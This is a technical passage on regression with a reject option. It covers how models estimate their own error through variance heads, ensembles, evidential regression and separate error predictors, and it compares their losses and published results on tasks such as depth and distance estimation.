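The best prediction also depends on the loss. For the images that could equally well show a car at 28 m or a wider one at 32 m, with a tolerance of 1 m, predicting the average of 30 m always fails, while predicting 28 m fails only half the time. If a network trained on squared error outputs 30 m, its exceedance probability is 1, and the system should use that value rather than the ideal predictor's 50% unless someone retrains the network.

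### Rejecting only for model error

Some methods deliberately ignore noise. *Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) presents one that rejects inputs where the training data do not determine the prediction closely enough. The method first finds the model with the lowest training error in a chosen class, such as linear functions. It then rejects an input if another model in the class fits the training data almost as well but gives a prediction for that input that differs by $\epsilon$ or more.

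The system can check this with two extra fits per input. One forces the model to predict $\hat f(x) + \epsilon$ at $x$, and the other forces it to predict $\hat f(x) - \epsilon$. If either fit increases the training error only slightly, the system rejects the input. For linear regression, El-Yaniv and Wiener derive a formula that replaces the extra fits.

With high probability, every accepted prediction is within $\epsilon$ of what the best model in the class would predict. Under certain conditions, the acceptance rate also approaches 100% as the training set grows. El-Yaniv and Wiener tested linear models trained on 30 examples and compared their method with rejecting the inputs furthest from the training data. Their method had lower test error on four of the five datasets they present and about equal error on the fifth.

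But a prediction can be close to that of the best model in the class and still be far from the actual outcome. With enough training data, this method would accept all four inputs in the first example, including the one with variance 25. It would also accept the biased input if the bias came from the class itself, for example because every well-fitting line misses a curve at the same place.

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) also leaves out noise. Its rule rejects an input when the expected regret (the expected loss minus that of the best predictor) exceeds the penalty for rejecting. In the biased example, the regret is 9 for the first input and zero for the others, so the rule rejects only the first. Its average loss, counting rejection penalties, is 11, twice that of the expected-loss rule.

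Whether this is a mistake depends on the fallback. Suppose the system defers to an expert who sees the same image, makes the best possible prediction from it and charges a fee $\delta$. The two options then cost

$$\text{answer: } \sigma^2(x) + (f^*(x) - f(x))^2, \qquad \text{defer: } \sigma^2(x) + \delta.$$

The noise cancels, so the system should defer when the squared model error exceeds $\delta$. A radar does not share the camera's noise, so a system that falls back on radar should use the total expected loss. Some applications may need to limit both the selective risk and the regret. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) proves that a threshold rule is optimal in this case too.

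### Training the predictor and the rejection rule together

In the expert example, the full penalty for a rejection varies with the input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by replacing $\lambda$ with a function $c(x)$. The ideal system rejects when the conditional variance exceeds $c(x)$. If the penalty is 12 on a motorway and 3 in a car park, the system should answer on the motorway with a variance of 9 but reject in the car park with a variance of 4. No single threshold on the variance can produce both decisions.

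Cheng and colleagues avoid estimating the variance. They train a predictor $h(x)$ together with a rejector $r(x)$, which accepts an input when its output is positive. The true cost jumps when $r(x)$ crosses zero, which makes it unsuitable for gradient-based training, so they use a smooth substitute. In one of the versions they consider, the loss for each training example is

$$a(x)\,(h(x) - y)^2 + (1 - a(x))\,c(x), \qquad a(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r(x)}}.$$

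The value $a(x)$ is a degree of acceptance between 0 and 1. With a rejection penalty of 6, an example with a squared error of 25 lowers it, and one with a squared error of 1 raises it. For a given input, the loss averaged over the possible true values is lowest with $a(x)$ close to 1 if the expected squared error is below the penalty, and close to 0 if it is above. Cheng and colleagues prove that minimising this kind of loss recovers both the conditional mean and the ideal decisions.

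Early in training, however, the predictor is so inaccurate that rejecting every example gives the lowest loss. Once $a(x)$ is near zero for every example, the squared errors have almost no weight and the predictor stops learning. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the predictor alone at first. When estimating age from face photographs, for example, they do this for the first 40 of 100 passes through the data.

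On those photographs, a model that always answered had a mean squared error of 100 (in squared years). With a penalty of 100 per rejection, the new method rejected 58% of test images and lowered the average loss, including penalties, to 93. With a penalty of 60, it rejected 95% and had an average loss of 59.8, barely below the 60 from rejecting everything. The gain was larger for estimates of how much of a breast-tissue image consists of tumour cells. With a penalty of 0.015, the average loss was 0.011, compared with 0.017 for always answering.

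Cheng and colleagues also compared their method with a plug-in rule and SelectiveNet at similar rejection rates. Their method had the lowest error on accepted inputs in 14 of 17 comparisons on four small datasets, but many of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

Joint training should help most when the model is too simple to fit all the data. A straight line can fit the accepted inputs better if it can ignore the rejected ones, whereas a flexible model can fit both. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) proves that ordinary training on all the data with squared error is suboptimal only if the class of models is not rich enough. If the class is rich enough, a team can train the predictor first and learn when to reject afterwards.

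### Models that output a distribution

Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, extend the rule to models that output a full probability distribution instead of a single number. They grade each output with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int (F(u) - \mathbb{1}\{y \leq u\})^2\, du,$$

where $F$ is the predicted cumulative distribution and $y$ the true value. Lower scores are better. If the model puts all its probability on one value, the score equals the absolute error.

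The best possible output is the true conditional distribution $F^*_x$. Its expected score, which Dombry and Zaoui call the entropy, is

$$\int F^*_x(u)\,(1 - F^*_x(u))\, du.$$

The ideal system accepts an input when this quantity is at most the penalty for rejecting. As in the plug-in procedure, Dombry and Zaoui estimate the distribution from labelled data and the threshold from unlabelled data, and the rejection rate again differs from its target by at most order $N^{-1/2}$.

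For a Gaussian distribution, the entropy is about 0.56 times the standard deviation, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the variance. Other distributions can give a different order. In the earlier comparison of tolerances, input A had moderate errors, while input B had small errors except for a 1% chance of a 30 m error. A variance rule rejects B first, but an entropy rule rejects A first, because the entropies are 1.13 m for A and 0.57 m for B. Entropy is therefore a poor choice where rare but very large errors are the main danger.

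Rejection also does not always make up for a weak model. In Dombry and Zaoui's test of predicting the strength of concrete, a random forest had an average CRPS of 3.55 with no rejection and 2.61 when it rejected half the inputs. A nearest-neighbour model had an average CRPS of 5.80 with no rejection and 3.63 when it rejected 90% of inputs, which was still slightly worse than the forest with no rejection.

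## Predicting variance alongside the estimate

The plug-in procedure needs one model for the prediction and another for its squared error. A single neural network can estimate both if it has an extra output, a design Nix and Weigend introduced in 1994. One output gives the prediction $\mu(x)$, and the other, called the variance head, gives a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for the same input. Such a network is called heteroscedastic because its variance changes with the input. The system can use $\sigma^2(x)$ as its error score with almost no extra computation.

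### The Gaussian loss

The training data contain true distances but no true variances, so the network has to learn the variance from its own errors. Nix and Weigend treat each true value as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and train the network to make the observed values as likely as possible. This amounts to minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which for one example is, up to a constant,

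$$L = \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \log \sigma(x).$$

The first term is the squared error divided by twice the variance, so it shrinks as the variance grows. The second term grows with the variance, which keeps the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. With a residual of 3 m, the loss is lowest at a variance of 9 m², the squared residual, where it is 1.6. It is 4.5 at a variance of 1 m² and 2.35 at 100 m².

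One input can go with many true values. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

$$\sigma^2(x) = \mathbb{E}[(Y - \mu(x))^2 \mid X = x].$$

The best variance to predict is therefore the expected squared residual, which includes both noise and model error. A system with an imperfect predictor should use this quantity to decide which outputs to reject.

A variance must be positive, but a network's raw output can be any number. Many networks therefore predict the logarithm $s = \log \sigma^2$, which turns the loss into $\frac{1}{2}s + \frac{1}{2}(y - \mu)^2 e^{-s}$. Predicting the logarithm also makes training steadier. With a residual of 3 and a variance of 0.01, the gradient is about −45,000 with respect to the variance but only about −450 with respect to its logarithm. The softplus function, $\log(1 + e^a)$, is another common way to keep the variance positive.

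A single Gaussian cannot represent a prediction that a car is at either 28 m or 32 m but not in between. Bishop and Qazaz describe the single-Gaussian model as a special case of the mixture density network, which can output several Gaussians for one input.

### The Laplace loss

Squared errors give a few very large residuals a lot of influence. If nine residuals are 1 m and the tenth is 20 m, the best Gaussian variance is 40.9 m², a standard deviation of 6.4 m. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and its loss uses the absolute error:

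$$L = \log b(x) + \frac{|y - \mu(x)|}{b(x)}.$$

The best scale $b(x)$ is the expected absolute residual, 2.9 m in this example, and the best prediction is the conditional median. At a given scale, a mislabelled frame that is off by 20 m affects the prediction no more than one that is off by 1 m.

One test for heavy tails is to count held-out residuals larger than three predicted standard deviations. The expected share is 0.27% for a Gaussian and 1.4% for a Laplace distribution. The Laplace loss is the better choice if the large residuals come from faulty labels, but it can make real errors that the system needs to catch look too unlikely. In the earlier comparison of tolerances, input B had a 1% chance of a 30 m error and was otherwise accurate. The best-fitting Laplace distribution gives B a 0.007% probability of an error above 6.7 m, far below the true 1%. The best-fitting Gaussian gives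 2.8%, which is too high but still leads the system to reject the right input.

### Why hard inputs can stay badly fitted

The Gaussian loss can also make the predictions worse. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, traced the problem to the gradient with respect to the prediction, which is

$$\frac{\mu(x) - y}{\sigma^2(x)}.$$

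A residual of 3 gives a gradient of 3 at a variance of 1, but only 0.33 once the variance has grown to 9. A point with a residual of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01 has a gradient of 10. The network therefore keeps refining points it already fits well and makes little progress on points with large errors, so their variances stay high.

This weighting is useful when high variance comes from noise, and Nix and Weigend presented it as a way to improve generalisation. But early in training, the network cannot distinguish a noisy input from one it has not yet learned to predict.

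Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient on the prediction becomes the residual divided by $\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary NLL, and setting it to 1 gives the prediction the same gradient as squared error.

| Residual | Variance | Gradient size, β = 0 | Gradient size, β = 0.5 | Gradient size, β = 1 |
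|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

They first demonstrated the fault on a sine curve with very little noise. The network fitted the curve after about 100,000 updates with squared error, but with the NLL, part of it was still badly fitted after 10 million. The result was similar across network sizes and learning rates. With β = 0.5, the network fitted the curve without difficulty.

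In a simulated task of predicting how an object slides when pushed, the root mean squared error was 0.0192 with the NLL, 0.0064 with β = 0.5 and 0.0068 with squared error. The NLL network had assigned high variance to some examples and so largely ignored them. Those examples involved non-trivial physical interactions and mattered most. For a simulated robot arm moving an object, β = 0.5 lowered the error from 0.00163 to 0.00096.

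The gains were less consistent elsewhere. Training with squared error gave the lowest prediction error, or statistically tied for it, on all 12 small public datasets, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the NLL. On indoor depth images, β = 0.5 reduced the error slightly but worsened the log-likelihood from −4.5 to −7.5. A Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails and allows for uncertainty about the variance, had the best or joint-best likelihood on ten of the 12 small datasets, but its predictions were often less accurate.

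In a system that can reject predictions, this fault mostly lowers the acceptance rate. The badly fitted inputs have high predicted variances, so the system rejects them even though a better-trained network could have made acceptable predictions for them. Seitzer and colleagues did not measure how well the predicted variances rank errors by size.

### Protecting the prediction

A simpler remedy is to train the prediction first with squared error, freeze it, and then train a separate network for the variance. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, point out that this requires someone to judge when the first stage has finished, and that the second network has to relearn basic features such as edge detectors. Their alternative trains both outputs at once but makes two changes:

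1. It multiplies the gradient on the prediction by the variance, which cancels the division and leaves the squared-error gradient.
2. It blocks the variance head's gradients from reaching the layers that the two outputs share.

The prediction then trains exactly as it would without a variance head, and Stirn and colleagues call the result "faithful". On data about the condition of naval propulsion systems, with targets scaled to unit variance, the root mean squared error was 0.533 with the NLL, 0.159 with β = 0.5 and 0.025 with the faithful method. The faithful method had the lowest error or tied for it on all 11 public datasets, while the NLL did so on one.

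However, blocking those gradients can remove information that the variance head needs. Suppose rain on the lens makes a distance estimate noisier without shifting it. Training a network only to predict distance does little to preserve information about the rain, so the variance head may not receive it. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) suspect that missing information of this kind explains their results on predicting molecular properties. In some cases, the faithful method's errors were larger on inputs with lower predicted variance. Rejecting the inputs with the highest predicted variance would then increase the selective risk.

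Another approach is to penalise large network weights. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trained networks with many combinations of penalties on the prediction and the variance. Too strong a penalty on the prediction made it nearly constant, and the variance head then treated all the variation in the data as noise. Too weak a penalty let the prediction pass through every training point. The change between these outcomes was often abrupt, which makes the penalties hard to tune. Wong-Toi and colleagues simplify the search by varying both penalties together, so that the prediction's share increases with the total penalty.

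They report lower prediction errors than β-NLL on five of six datasets, but the comparison is hard to interpret because some of the β-NLL training runs evidently failed. On data about the drag of yacht hulls, β-NLL had a mean squared error of 340, although always predicting the average would give about 1 on data scaled this way. Seitzer and colleagues had no such failure on the same data.

### Variances that are too small

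Small training residuals are a problem for variance heads, as they are for the plug-in procedure. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, including the noise, and the variances that minimise the loss then approach zero. If the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 m for a new input and its error is 2 m, the squared error is 400 times the predicted variance.

Jordahn and colleagues found this in all four of the jointly trained methods they compared: the NLL, β-NLL, the faithful method, and a reparameterised NLL. The table shows the test NLL for estimating age from photographs of faces, before and after they multiplied all of a model's variances by one constant.

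| Method | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 27.4 | 3.37 |
| NLL, natural parameters | 54.9 | 3.41 |
| β-NLL | 12.1 | 3.32 |
| Faithful | 104 | 3.60 |

The best constant has a simple formula. For $n$ held-out examples with residuals $r_i$ and predicted variances $\sigma_i^2$, it is

$$k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose three held-out frames have squared residuals of 1, 4 and 9 m² and predicted variances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.09 m². The ratios are 100, 200 and 100, so $k$, their mean, is 133 and the rescaled variances are 1.3, 2.7 and 12 m². With a rejection penalty of 6 m², the system would accept all three frames before rescaling but reject the third afterwards.

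Rescaling keeps the order of the scores, so it matters only when the system uses the variance itself, such as to compare it with a penalty or calculate an exceedance probability. In many of Jordahn and colleagues' tests, the order was good even though the scale was badly wrong. But on four energy-related properties of molecules, the jointly trained heads gave nearly constant variances, which are little use for ranking. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, generally did not help either, and it made the likelihoods worse on the face photographs.

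Changing the loss does not solve the problem if the variance head still learns from training residuals. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested this on networks that infer a simulation's parameters from its output. Cross-fitting splits the data and fits the variance to residuals on parts the mean network has not seen. Changing the loss to β-NLL improved log-likelihood less than a tenth as much as cross-fitting did, and the network remained overconfident.

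Jordahn and colleagues instead train a network only to predict the estimate, freeze it, and fit small linear variance heads to its residuals on held-out data. Each head uses a different layer, because the last layer often doesn't encode the variance in a form a linear head can use. Averaging the heads' predicted distributions gave the lowest NLL on 10 of 13 tasks, and β-NLL was best on the other three. For one molecular property, the heads needed only 200 held-out examples to outperform the jointly trained networks. On two large chemistry models, they ranked errors almost as well as an oracle given the true errors.

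### Conflicting results about accuracy

Jordahn and colleagues did not find the training fault that Seitzer and colleagues described. They trained each network until its predictions stopped improving on held-out data. Training with the NLL gave a mean absolute error at most about 7% higher than training with squared error, and on several tasks the error was lower. They suggest that earlier researchers may have stopped training when the held-out NLL was lowest, while the predictions were still improving.

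That could explain some of the poor results, but not the one on the sine curve, where the fault persisted after 10 million updates. The disagreement likely arises because the fault depends on the data. It is worst when some regions are nearly noise-free and easy to fit while others are hard, because the variances then differ greatly.

Other recent work also reports that a variance head can improve the prediction. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), networks that approximate particle physics calculations were more accurate when trained with the ordinary Gaussian loss than with squared error. The natural-parameter alternative, in which the network predicts $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$ instead of the mean and variance, was the least accurate on noise-free data. *Halo* (2026) argues that learning the variance improves time-series forecasts even for users who need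 only the forecast, and uses β-NLL with β = 0.5 as its Gaussian loss.

The evidence for fitting or correcting the variance on held-out data is stronger than the evidence for any particular loss. For joint training, β = 0.5 is a reasonable starting point, but developers should compare it with squared error on their own task.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A variance head learns from residuals, so it gets no training signal in regions without data. If the training images contain only cars and vans, the network may give a motorcycle a distance that is far too long and a variance typical of a car. Nemani and colleagues note that neural networks tend to make large errors on such inputs. The predicted variance may rise for these inputs, but the loss does not require it to.

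Jordahn and colleagues tested whether networks trained on one collection of molecules gave higher variances for molecules from another. The AUROC for telling the two collections apart ranged from 0.40, worse than chance, to 0.97, depending on the method and the property. A better likelihood on familiar molecules did not guarantee better separation. For one energy property, the heads fitted afterwards had a much better NLL than the jointly trained network (−3.46 compared with −2.93) but a lower AUROC (0.71 compared with 0.91).

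### Deep ensembles

Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017, are a common way to estimate model error. A developer trains several networks, each with its own variance head and different random starting weights. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, but may extrapolate differently elsewhere.

The ensemble's prediction is the average $\bar\mu$ of the members' predictions. For $M$ members, the combined variance is

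$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m(x) - \bar\mu(x))^2.$$

The first term, the average predicted variance, is meant to represent noise, and the second, the disagreement between members, is meant to represent model error. Suppose three members estimate a distance from an image as 27, 30 and 33 m, with variances of 3, 4 and 5 m². The average variance is 4 m² and the disagreement is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6 m², for a total of 10 m². If all three predict 30 m with a variance of 10 m² for a second image, the total is the same, but all of it counts as noise. A system that falls back on radar would treat the two images alike. A system that defers to an expert who sees the same image has more to gain from deferring on the first.

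Neither term measures exactly what it is meant to. If all the members treat a motorcycle as a distant car, they will predict similar wrong distances, and their disagreement won't reflect the shared error. A variance head fitted to held-out residuals already includes some model error in its estimate, so adding the disagreement counts part of that error twice.

*Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found ensembles of this kind to be the strongest existing method on image regression tasks, though very sensitive to the choice of β. In one task, counting cells in microscope images, 95% prediction intervals contained 94% of the true values when the training data covered the full range of counts. Coverage fell to 75% when the training data left out a middle range and to 56% when they left out the extremes.

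An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compared a five-member ensemble with a single network of a different design for estimating forest biomass from satellite laser measurements. The ensemble took about ten times as much computation as the single network, and the spread of its errors was still 1.76 times what its predicted standard deviations implied. Multiplying its predicted variances by about 3.1 would correct this.

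### Evidential regression

Deep evidential regression, which Amini and colleagues proposed in 2020, aims to separate noise from model error with a single network. Besides the prediction $\mu$, the network has three outputs, written here as $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\omega$. Together they describe a distribution over possible means and variances, from which the method calculates

$$\text{noise} = \frac{\omega}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{model error} = \frac{\omega}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}.$$

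The output $\nu$ acts like a count of observations supporting the prediction, so a higher value means less model error. Averaging over the possible means and variances gives a Student's t-distribution for the true value, and training maximises its likelihood. To discourage high evidence for wrong predictions, the loss also includes a penalty of $|y - \mu|(2\nu + \alpha)$, multiplied by a developer-chosen weight. *EviDep* (2026), a system for estimating the severity of depression, still uses this loss.

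The likelihood cannot determine how much of the total variance is noise and how much is model error. With $\alpha = 2$, setting $\nu = 1$ and $\omega = 2$ gives a noise of 2 and a model error of 2, while setting $\nu = 1/3$ and $\omega = 1$ gives a noise of 1 and a model error of 3. Both pairs produce the same t-distribution, so they fit any dataset equally well. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin raised this objection in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022).

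The penalty then determines which pair the model learns. For a residual of 1, it is 4 for the first pair and 2.7 for the second, so training pushes the model towards the second however much data lies near the input. The model-error output therefore partly reflects the form of the penalty and the length of training. It may still rise on unfamiliar inputs, but a developer has to test that. The total variance does not have this problem and can be used as an error score, like the output of an ordinary variance head.

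### Checking a variance head

The first check is to train the same network without the variance head and compare the prediction errors, as Stirn and colleagues recommend. The second is to compare the head's held-out NLL with that of a constant variance. The best constant is the mean squared residual, as *Variational Variance* (2020) explains. On the face photographs, Jordahn and colleagues' constant-variance model had an NLL of 3.43, lower and therefore better than the faithful method's 3.60.

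The ratio of squared residual to predicted variance should average close to 1 on held-out data that the developer did not use to fit or rescale the variance. It should also average close to 1 within groups of these inputs with similar predicted variances, since overestimates and underestimates of the variance can cancel in the overall average.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
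| Less accurate than the same network without a variance head | Hard inputs have too little weight | β-NLL, or training the prediction first |
| Ratio near 1 on training data but far above 1 on held-out data | Variances fitted to training residuals | Rescaling, or refitting the head on held-out data |
| Average ratio near 1, but too high in some groups and too low in others | One constant cannot correct the variances | Refitting the head on held-out data |
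| Nearly the same variance for every input | Missing information or too strong a penalty | Heads on earlier layers, or a weaker penalty |
| More than about 1% of errors above three standard deviations, even after rescaling | Heavy tails | Checking the labels, then a Laplace or Student's t loss |
| Low variance on a type of input left out of training | No residuals to learn from | An ensemble, or a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs |

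The last symptom appears only if the developer deliberately leaves something out of the training data, such as motorcycles, and then tests on it. An ordinary random split puts motorcycles in both the training and test data, so it cannot reveal the problem.

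## Training a model to predict the error or to reject

A developer can also leave a finished model unchanged and train a second model, an error predictor, on the first model's errors. This suits a distance network that comes from a supplier or that would need new safety approval after any change. A developer can instead train the regression model together with a gate, an output that accepts or rejects each input. The gate learns this decision directly, without estimating the size of the error.

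### Why the size of an error can be predictable

One objection to error predictors is that they should have nothing to learn. If the input contains enough information to predict an error, the main model could have used it to avoid the error.

This is true of the signed error. If the average residual for some kind of image is +3 m, adding 3 m to the prediction removes it. But a model can have an average residual of zero for every input and still make much larger errors on some inputs than on others. For the image that could show a car at 28 m or a wider one at 32 m, the best prediction is 30 m, which is always off by 2 m. An error predictor can learn that the error is 2 m, but the main model cannot use this to improve its estimate, because it cannot tell from the image whether the estimate is too high or too low.

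The objection still holds for consistent bias. One of the four inputs in the earlier example had a variance of 1 and a bias of 3, so the best rule for that fixed model rejected it. Correcting the bias would lower the input's expected squared error from 10 to 1, so the system could accept it. The average loss over the four inputs would fall from 5.5 to 4.25. Developers should therefore first fit a model to the signed residuals. If adding its output to the predictions lowers the error on fresh data, correcting those predictions is better than rejecting them.

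The objection also holds for errors that neither model can detect. If the main network represents a motorcycle as a distant car, an error predictor that uses the network's internal features will probably output the typical error for a distant car. An error predictor that processes the image separately might detect the motorcycle, but a better distance network might detect it too.

### Collecting the residuals

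Like a variance head, an error predictor should learn from held-out residuals. In an extreme case, the main model is a nearest-neighbour model that copies the true value of the most similar training example. Each training input is most similar to itself, so every training residual is zero. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 m² in dry weather and 25 m² in rain. The expected squared errors on new inputs are then about 2 and 50 m², because each error combines the noise in the new value with the noise in the copied one. An error predictor fitted to the training residuals would output zero in both conditions, and no rescaling could recover the difference.

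The gap is smaller for simpler models but can still be large. A linear regression with 50 coefficients, fitted to 100 examples with a noise variance of 4 m², has an average squared residual of 2 m² on those examples and 6 m² on new measurements at the same inputs.

The simplest way to get residuals on examples the model hasn't trained on is to set aside some labelled data for the error predictor. If data are scarce, cross-validation gives every example a held-out residual. The developer splits the data into five parts, trains the model on four, computes the residuals on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. These residuals tend to be slightly larger than the final model's errors on new data, because the final model trains on all the data.

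Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen (2023), in *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation*, compared training and cross-validated residuals on 69 tabular datasets. They tested the plug-in rule with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and allowed it to miss its target acceptance rate by five percentage points. With training residuals, the rule met the target in only about 41% of runs overall and 8.8% of runs on datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples. With cross-validated residuals, it met the target in about 90% of runs overall.

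Overfitting, which Pugnana and colleagues blame, cannot be the whole explanation, since a quantile threshold should meet its target even with useless scores. Tied scores are a likely cause. If the training residuals are almost zero, the error predictor may give many inputs the same score, and the system must then accept or reject them together. With linear regression, which overfits less, the plug-in rule that used training residuals ranked first, though not significantly ahead of the version that used cross-validated residuals.

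### Choosing the target

An error predictor trained with squared loss learns the average of its target for each kind of input, so the target determines what its output means. The table shows this for inputs A and B from the earlier comparison of tolerances. A has moderate errors, while B has small errors except for a 1% chance of a 30 m error.

| Target | What the output estimates | Input A | Input B |
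|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean squared error | 4 m² | 9.2 m² |
| Absolute error | Mean absolute error | 1.6 m | 0.7 m |
| Logarithm of squared error | Geometric mean of squared error, after undoing the logarithm | 1.1 m² | 0.08 m² |
| Failure, yes or no (tolerance 6.7 m) | Exceedance probability | 0.09% | 1% |

The yes-or-no target matches the tolerance best, but it discards the size of the error. If 1% of predictions fail, 10,000 held-out frames contain only about 100 failures to learn from. A new tolerance also requires a new error predictor, so Hecker and colleagues trained one for each of their three pairs of limits.

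Using squared error as the error predictor's target makes training sensitive to outliers, so a few mislabelled frames can dominate the fit. If the predictor's output starts near zero, a frame with a 20 m error has 100 times as much influence on the first update as a frame with a 2 m error. If the target is absolute error, the ratio is only ten.

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) used the logarithm of the error in several experiments because the errors varied over several orders of magnitude. But the logarithm gives less weight to rare large errors. In the table, it makes B's score about 14 times lower than A's, although B is the more dangerous input for the braking controller.

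Yu, Franchi and Aldea (2021), in *SLURP*, limit the influence of outliers by compressing the absolute error to a value between 0 and 1. For depth estimation, their target is

$$\tanh\left(\frac{|y - f(x)|}{80}\right).$$

An error of 1 m becomes 0.0125, 20 m becomes 0.24 and 80 m becomes 0.76. The error predictor is trained with cross-entropy, a loss more common in classification. Predicting the average target still minimises this loss, but it penalises a given mistake more when the target is close to zero, so the many small errors have more influence on training.

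Replacing squared loss with cross-entropy made little difference on the driving images first used for training. After further training on Cityscapes, a second set of street images, the AUROC for finding badly estimated pixels was 0.85 with cross-entropy and 0.77 with squared loss.

A more drastic option is to discard the errors' numerical values. Yu, Franchi and colleagues (2023), in *Discretization-Induced Dirichlet Posterior for Robust Uncertainty Quantification on Regression*, sort the errors and divide them into classes containing equal numbers of errors. With three classes, errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 1 and 30 m become two small, two medium and two large ones. The 30 m error no longer dominates training, but the error predictor cannot distinguish it from the 1 m error.

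The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over the classes, which describes how likely each class is and how much evidence supports those probabilities. A small amount of evidence indicates high model error. A separate network estimates noise from the numerical errors, and the researchers found that a Laplace loss made this estimate more robust than the alternatives they tried. They tested the combination on age estimation, depth estimation and image enlargement.

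Equal-sized classes are poorly suited to a system that must catch rare failures. With ten classes and a 1% failure rate, at least 90% of the predictions in the worst class are not failures. For depth maps, the method also sorts each image's pixels separately. Every image then has the same number of pixels in the worst class, so the class labels cannot show that one image is worse than another.

### Choosing the inputs

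An error predictor can use the raw input, the main model's internal features, its prediction, or a combination of these. SLURP uses the image and the predicted depth map. Yu and colleagues had noticed that depth errors cluster along the edges of objects in the predicted map and around small or distant objects that the map misses. Their side network extracts features from both inputs, combines them at several resolutions, and outputs an error score for every pixel. It can reuse the depth network's image encoder, which saves computation.

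The prediction was a more useful input than the image. On KITTI, the AUROC was 0.879 with the image alone, 0.890 with the predicted depth map alone and 0.895 with both. The difference was much larger for optical flow, the motion of each pixel between two video frames. A side network trained on synthetic images and tested on real driving scenes had an AUROC of 0.59 with the image alone and 0.80 with the predicted motion, whether or not it also used the image.

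Lahlou and colleagues add two inputs to the error predictor, intended to reveal unfamiliar data: an estimate of the density of the training data near the example, and a variance from a model such as an ensemble. They tested this on an image classifier that was given pictures unlike its training data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.35 with the image alone and 0.42 with only density and variance. Adding the image lowered it to 0.38, probably because the error predictor overfitted to details of the images.

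To give the error predictor examples of unfamiliar inputs, they also trained five copies of the classifier, each without two of the ten classes, and recorded each copy's errors on the classes it had not seen. A developer of a distance network could do the same by training a copy without motorcycles and collecting its errors on motorcycles. The error predictor could then learn from large errors on an unfamiliar vehicle. Whether it recognises other unfamiliar vehicles depends on how well density and variance generalise.

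### How well error predictors work

On KITTI, SLURP ranked errors about as well as an ensemble of three depth networks with three variance networks (AUROC 0.895 versus 0.897), and the whole system took 88 ms per image instead of 286 ms. Yu and colleagues trained the side network on the same images as the depth network, so training it on held-out residuals might have improved it. The test ranked individual pixels, and a score that finds the worst pixels in an image may be less good at finding the worst images.

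When the models trained on KITTI were applied directly to Cityscapes, SLURP's AUROC fell to 0.40, worse than random ranking, and none of the six methods compared scored above 0.52. The depth network had also largely failed, with only 18% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. After further training on Cityscapes, SLURP's AUROC rose to 0.85. On versions of the images with rain, it was about 0.79 to 0.80, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 for the ensemble. An error predictor may therefore handle worse weather in a familiar setting, but it can fail along with the main model in a new one.

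Lahlou and colleagues tested error prediction on a regression task, predicting how strongly pairs of cancer drugs reinforce each other. They trained the main model on half of the training data and the error predictor on the model's errors on the other half. The correlation between predicted and actual error sizes was 0.47, compared with 0.30 for an ensemble of three networks. Both methods predicted errors that were much too small. Intervals meant to contain 68% of the true values contained 36% with the error predictor and 11% with the ensemble.

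A correlation of 0.47 is better than it sounds, because an error predictor estimates only the average size of an error. When Lahlou and colleagues simulated errors using their predicted standard deviations as the true ones, the correlation was still only 0.63.

### Separating model error from noise

DEUP, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, isolates the model error by subtracting an estimate of the noise:

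$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x),$$

where $e(x)$ is the predicted squared error, $a(x)$ is the estimated noise variance and $u(x)$ is the estimated model error. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, $u(x)$ can include a bias that all the networks share.

The noise estimate $a(x)$ can come from a model trained on repeated measurements. If a laboratory measures the same drug pair twice and gets 10 and 14, half the squared difference, 8, is an unbiased estimate of the noise variance, and the model is trained on many such values. If the predicted squared error is 20 and $a(x)$ is 8, subtracting gives a model error of about 12. Because both numbers are estimates, the difference can be negative, so Lahlou and colleagues suggest clipping it.

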